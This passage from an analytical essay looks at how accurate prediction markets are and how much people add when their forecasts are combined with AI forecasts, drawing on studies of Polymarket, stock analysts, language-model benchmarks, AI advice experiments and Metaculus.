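*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* proposes protecting informed trading but excluding contracts that tempt traders to change the outcome. French authorities are investigating one possible example, in which someone may have pointed a hair dryer at an airport's temperature sensor after betting on the weather.

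### How accurate prices were in 2026

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they settled. But someone who always predicted No would also have been right most of the time, because 74% of its Yes/No markets had settled as No by September 2026.

Fan and colleagues instead examined 208 geopolitical events that did happen, none of them scheduled in advance, and found the first report of each on the web. They compared these events with 51 interest rate decisions by central banks:

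| Time before the news | Geopolitical events priced at 50% or more | Central bank decisions priced at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| One minute | 78% | |

A day before the news, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but 32 cents for military strikes. Contracts with more trading did not give earlier warning.

A low price before a strike isn't necessarily a mistake. If 100 possible strikes each have a 30% chance and 30 of them happen, a perfect forecaster will have given each of those 30 a probability of 30%, and this measure will count them all as misses. The results show how much uncertainty remained in the market before the strikes. Private information is worth most in such cases, and reading more public documents may help least.

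Prices were especially poor indicators of when an event would happen. Only about one-eighth of the information in them concerned timing. Combining the prices for all the deadlines gave somewhat better warnings of events within seven days than reading one contract. When each method caught half of the events, 26.5% of the combined warnings were right, compared with 21.1% of those from a single contract.

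Gomez-Cram writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes one day before earnings announcements, compared with 62% for analysts. Some analysts' forecasts may have been weeks old by then, while the market price could include the latest news.

Mancino and colleagues studied 679 of Polymarket's largest markets up to March 2026. A week before settlement, the price was within 25 points of the outcome in 76% of them. They call these markets well calibrated, but they didn't test whether events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time, which is what calibration means. In the week before the 2024 presidential election, the contract on Donald Trump winning cost 67 cents. He won, so the price was 33 points from the outcome and missed their cut-off, although 67% may have been a good forecast.

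These studies can't show whether AI traders have made prices more or less accurate. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar questions over several years and estimate how much of the trading in each market relied on AI forecasts.

### Wallets are not people

One person can trade from many accounts, so Fan and colleagues point out that profits are even more concentrated among people than among accounts. Using many accounts also affects tests of skill, because a good trader who opens a new account for every event will look like a string of insiders or lucky newcomers. An account that loses steadily may belong to someone using it to offset the risk of a winning position on Kalshi.

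In wash trading, a person trades between accounts they control, or with partners, to make a market look busier rather than to bet on its outcome. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports Columbia University researchers' estimate that wash trading made up 25% of Polymarket's trading on average over three years. Fan and colleagues removed suspected wash trades before analysing prices. These trades made up 13.8% of the shares traded in their geopolitical markets.

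Labels such as "bot" and "market maker" are guesses based on how an account trades. The blockchain shows completed trades but not the offers a trader posted and withdrew, and posting and withdrawing offers is much of what a market maker does. An account that trades thousands of times a day is almost certainly run by a program, but that program may not use AI. An AI forecaster that places two bets a week looks like a person trading without AI, and so does a person who asks an AI for a probability and enters the order by hand.

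## What people add when their forecasts are combined with AI forecasts

Researchers can measure how much people know that AI forecasters don't by combining people's forecasts with AI forecasts and seeing how much the accuracy improves. This is more direct than using trading records, which can't show how much people add.

A person can improve an AI forecast even if they are less accurate than the AI. Suppose the best available estimate is 60%, an AI pool's forecast is 65% and a person's is 50%. The person's error is twice as large, but in the opposite direction. A weighted average that gives the person one-third of the weight is 60%, which matches the best estimate.

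### The best weight on a person

Call the variance of the AI pool's errors Va, the variance of the person's errors Vh, and the covariance between them C. If the person gets a weight of w and the pool gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

(1 − w)²Va + w²Vh + 2w(1 − w)C

which is smallest when

w = (Va − C) / (Va + Vh − 2C)

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for Brier scores, building on 1969 work by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger.

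If 100 AI forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.77, their average has an error variance of 0.772. A person with an error variance of 2 is much less accurate than this pool. But if the person's errors are independent of the pool's, the best combined forecast gives the person a weight of 0.772/2.772, or 0.28, and has an error variance of 0.557, which is 28% lower than the pool's. Adding another 100 AI forecasters instead would lower the variance by less than 0.2%.

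A platform that counted the person as one of 101 equal forecasters would waste most of this benefit, because the variance would fall by only 2%. The benefit also shrinks quickly if the person tends to make the same mistakes as the AI pool:

| Correlation between the person's errors and the pool's | Best weight on the person | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% |
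| 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.62 | 0% | 0% |

Above 0.62, the person mostly makes larger versions of the pool's mistakes, so the formula gives the person's forecast a negative weight. The best forecast would be the pool's, moved slightly away from the person's.

Surprising outcomes inflate the correlation between two forecasters' errors, but they don't distort this weight if they are unrelated to the forecasters' own mistakes. They then add the same amount to Va, Vh and C, which cancels out of the formula. The example still needs a correction, because Spiro's raw correlation of 0.77 includes such surprises, while the assumption that the person is independent excludes them. With the corrected correlation of about 0.53, the person's best weight would be 21%.

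Using a single weight for all questions also loses accuracy when someone knows a lot about a few of them. Suppose the person's error variance is 0.2 on one question in five and 2.45 on the rest, which still averages 2. Giving the person 79% of the weight on the first kind of question and 24% on the rest would cut the pool's variance by 35% instead of 28%. But this works only if people know which questions they are good at. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) similarly concludes that people who are less accurate than language models at predicting the results of neuroscience studies can still improve a team if their confidence is a good guide to their accuracy and different items are difficult for them than for the models.

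### Stock analysts and a machine

Stock analysts publish dated forecasts, so they can be compared with a machine's over many years. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, collected 948,054 forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead, made by 11,341 analysts. They trained a program on company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures, but deliberately left out the analysts' forecasts. The program combined several older machine-learning methods and was not a language model.

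The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024) gives the final figures. The program beat the analysts in 54.5% of predictions between 2001 and 2018. Correcting the analysts' predictable biases, such as those from their incentives, raised their share of wins only from 45.5% to 46.5%. In the 2022 draft, which used price targets instead of returns, the same correction raised their share from 44.2% to 48.2%. How much of the machine's lead came from human bias therefore depends heavily on how one measures the forecasts.

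The program did best when there was a lot of clear public information. Analysts did better with small companies whose shares were hard to trade, and with companies whose value lay in intangible assets such as research or a strong team. They also did better when a company was at risk of financial distress or its competitors were changing fast. Cao and colleagues conclude that people do better when background knowledge of a company or industry matters most.

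Some of that knowledge may be private, from conversations with managers or suppliers, and some may be better judgment about public facts. The data don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters now because a language model can read about a company's research and staff in a way the older program could not, but it doesn't have access to what a supplier told an analyst in private.

Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the program's data. In the draft, the new version beat the original in 55.8% of forecasts, a modest win rate that doesn't measure how large the improvements were. The clearer benefit was avoiding extreme errors, which the draft defines as those worse than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company in the previous three years. According to Maryland Smith Research, the combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the program's.

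Analysts did worse on their own when there was a lot of public information, but they contributed as much to the combined forecast then as when there was little. Analysts at small brokers also contributed about as much as those at large ones, although they were less accurate on their own. Both results fit the formula, in which a person's value to a pool depends on more than their own accuracy.

### How much weight people earn

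Recent studies have fitted similar weights to forecasts from language models. In most of these studies, the human forecast is a market price or a crowd's pooled forecast, which may include some bots' forecasts.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four language models without search on 4,974 questions. The best model's Brier score was 0.095, clearly worse than the 0.076 for outside forecasts, which came mostly from markets and crowds. Combining the models' forecasts with the outside forecasts still improved the score to 0.073. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but it could have been due to chance.

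| Human side of the pool | Weight on it |
|---|---|
| Markets and crowds with the fewest participants (Tiwari and colleagues) | 80% |
| Markets and crowds with the most participants (Tiwari and colleagues) | 97% |
| Busy prediction markets (Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster) | 67% |
| ForecastBench market questions (Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster) | 14% |

The first two weights fit the idea that a large crowd has already found most of what a model could add. But the models were old or small and couldn't look anything up, so a current system should get more weight.

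*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested Bridgewater's system, which could search, and gave the market price a weight of 14%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 58%. Mixing in the price made the forecast slightly worse on those questions. But the AI forecast may already have used the price, because its Brier score of 0.075 matches that of the version that had seen it. If so, the low weight doesn't mean that people's judgment was worth little, since the AI forecast already included it.

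In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark published in November, the best combination of market and AI forecasts would have given the market, which represents people here, 100% of the weight. On the final forecasts, the average of four language models had a Brier score of 0.219, and the market had a score of 0.176. A mixture with 20% of the weight on the models scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. These scores imply that the average squared gap between the models' forecasts and the market's was about 0.034. Putting some weight on the models would have helped only if that gap were larger than the difference between the two Brier scores, which was 0.043.

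Other evidence favours AI. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the answers. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the people and 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. No team of people and models beat Gemini alone.

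The test put the teams at a disadvantage because they were compared with Gemini, which was chosen as the standard after the results showed it had performed best. With 30 projects, some of its lead may be luck. The managers saw the same project information as the models, so the experiment tested how well they interpreted public facts. Someone who had worked with one of the founders might have added more.

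Poorly chosen weights can also hide what a weaker forecaster adds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined the forecasts within each of 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters from ForecastBench. With equal weights, 66% of the pairs were at least as accurate as both of their members. That share rose to 96% when the weights were fitted to a random half of the questions and tested on the other half. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so part of the gain may have come from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

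Fitting weights requires a record of past forecasts, but AI systems change every few months. Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows their own accuracy but is unsure how accurate the AI is. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, the person can use its forecasts in a way guaranteed to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person.

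Byun and Wilder's test on 43 social science experiments illustrates why correlation matters. Adding GPT-5's ordinary predictions to people's predictions reduced the squared error by about 3%. When they told GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view, its own predictions got worse, but its errors became negatively correlated with people's errors, and the combination reduced the squared error by about 6%. No other prompt they tried made a correlation negative, and 43 experiments are too few to tell how reliable the gain is.

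### Advice before a forecast, or a mixture afterwards

Many people will read an AI forecast before making their own, and this helps most of them. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people one of two assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo. One followed the methods of superforecasters, and the other was deliberately overconfident and neglected how often similar events had happened before. Among 991 participants, access to an assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

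Even the badly designed assistant helped, so the advice may not have been the main reason forecasts improved. People may also have thought longer or learned background facts from the conversation. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the trial can't separate these explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent loss of diversity in the forecasts.

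*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how much ordinary users follow forecasting advice. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and could then revise. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. When two AIs advised them, they kept about one-third of the weight on their own first forecast. Their revised forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones.

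The same advice can still make a large crowd less accurate, even if nobody follows it completely. In the earlier example of a shared adviser, people's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and the AI's errors have a variance of 0.5. If the AI's errors are independent of theirs, each person does best by putting two-thirds of the weight on the AI, which cuts the variance of their own errors from 1 to 0.33. If ten people do this, the variance of their average falls from 0.28 to 0.25. In a very large crowd, it rises from 0.20 to 0.24, because averaging had already removed most of the people's separate errors and can't remove the AI's errors, which they now all share.

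Someone who wants the best pooled forecast should therefore collect people's forecasts before showing them the AI's, then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for this kind of independent aggregation. Studies that gave models outside forecasts also support it. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), giving GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast made them between 17% and 28% more accurate, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts did better. Tiwari and colleagues found that when models were shown the outside forecast first, the maximum gain from combining forecasts fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007 Brier points.

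### Did the Metaculus crowd follow ChatGPT?

A platform can't collect independent forecasts from people who have already consulted the same models. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first one after the start of February 2023.

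The crowd did tend to move towards what language models predicted. But both the crowd and the models may simply have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro estimated the two influences together:

crowd's change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (AI forecast − old forecast)

If the AI forecast was ten points above the crowd's earlier forecast, the crowd moved up by an extra 0.23 points. This effect was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36), but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Spiro estimates that a study would need about 500 such questions to have a good chance of detecting it.

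The 95% interval for the pull runs from −0.027 to 0.073. Even the top of that range is far below the weight of 0.55 or more that ordinary users gave to AI advice, so the Metaculus crowd as a whole was not following these AI forecasts to the same extent. However, the AI forecasts in the test came from models that Spiro ran in 2025. In early 2023, ChatGPT had been available to forecasters for only about two months, and its answers may have been quite different from those of the 2025 models. The crowd's forecast is also a median, so a minority of people copying a model would hardly move it.

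Spiro's other test measured how far the models' forecasts and the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low, on average, in each of five topics, such as health and technology. The correlation between the models' biases and the crowd's fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch to −0.28 afterward. It should have risen if people were adopting the models' errors.

Spiro suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases, and that forecasters may later have learned to correct for them. A simpler possible explanation is that the earlier and later crowds forecast different questions. About three-quarters of the questions came from before ChatGPT, so the models' biases and the earlier crowd's biases reflected many of the same surprising outcomes, while the later crowd's biases reflected different ones. The fall could also be due to chance, since there were only five topics and one of them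 had just six later questions.

Metaculus forecasters had good reason to ignore AI forecasts at the time, since even the later models that Spiro tested were much less accurate than the crowd. That reason is disappearing. The Forecasting Research Institute now says the best AI systems are likely as accurate as superforecasters, so skilled forecasters who pay attention to accuracy may end up consulting AI as much as ordinary users do.

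### Investment articles written with AI

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study by Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis of companies. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of articles that detection software classified as AI-assisted rose from 1.6% to 13.5%. In 2023, the site began treating the use of AI as plagiarism, and the share fell steeply.

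Trading in a company's shares was 15.6% higher in the ten minutes after a human-written article than in the ten minutes before, and 8.0% higher after an AI-assisted one. AI-assisted articles also moved prices less and attracted fewer comments. The most likely reason is that they mostly repeated public information already reflected in the price, although readers may also have distrusted articles that looked machine-written. AI-assisted articles had a larger effect when their writers had at least 18 months' experience on the site than when they had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. The experienced writers may have added their own knowledge, or their readers may already have trusted them.

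However, authors who used AI published a third more articles and covered neglected small companies. The proportion of companies with any coverage rose from about 40% to 47%. The newly covered companies' shares became easier to trade, and their prices reflected news faster. Even an average summary of public facts could be useful when nobody else had been writing about a company.

The study doesn't measure whether the AI-assisted articles made the same mistakes. A site could expand its coverage while its articles became less independent of one another, and neither trading volume nor the speed of price changes would show this.

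### People with years of AI advice behind them

Nearly all the people in these studies had learned to forecast without AI. The analysts in Cao and colleagues' study made their predictions before 2019, and Spiro's forecasters had barely begun to use ChatGPT. Participants in the advice experiments had developed their judgment elsewhere, and researchers observed them only during the experiments. The weights people earned in these combined forecasts may therefore not apply to someone who has consulted an AI forecaster on every question since leaving school.

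Such a person could be better or worse than today's forecasters. Cao and colleagues point out that cheap chess programs were followed by more and better human players. But chess players still have to find their own moves in a game, while a forecaster can submit the AI's number. Forecasters may also make less effort to learn if the AI's advice is good, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

A year-long trial could help to settle this. Researchers could randomly assign new forecasters to work with or without AI, then ask both groups to forecast new questions without it. They should measure each group's accuracy and how strongly its errors correlate with an AI pool's. In the example with 100 AI forecasters, a person whose error variance rose from 2 to 4 would still cut the pool's variance by 16%. A person whose error variance stayed at 2, but whose errors came to have a correlation of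 0.5 with the pool's, would cut it by only 2%.
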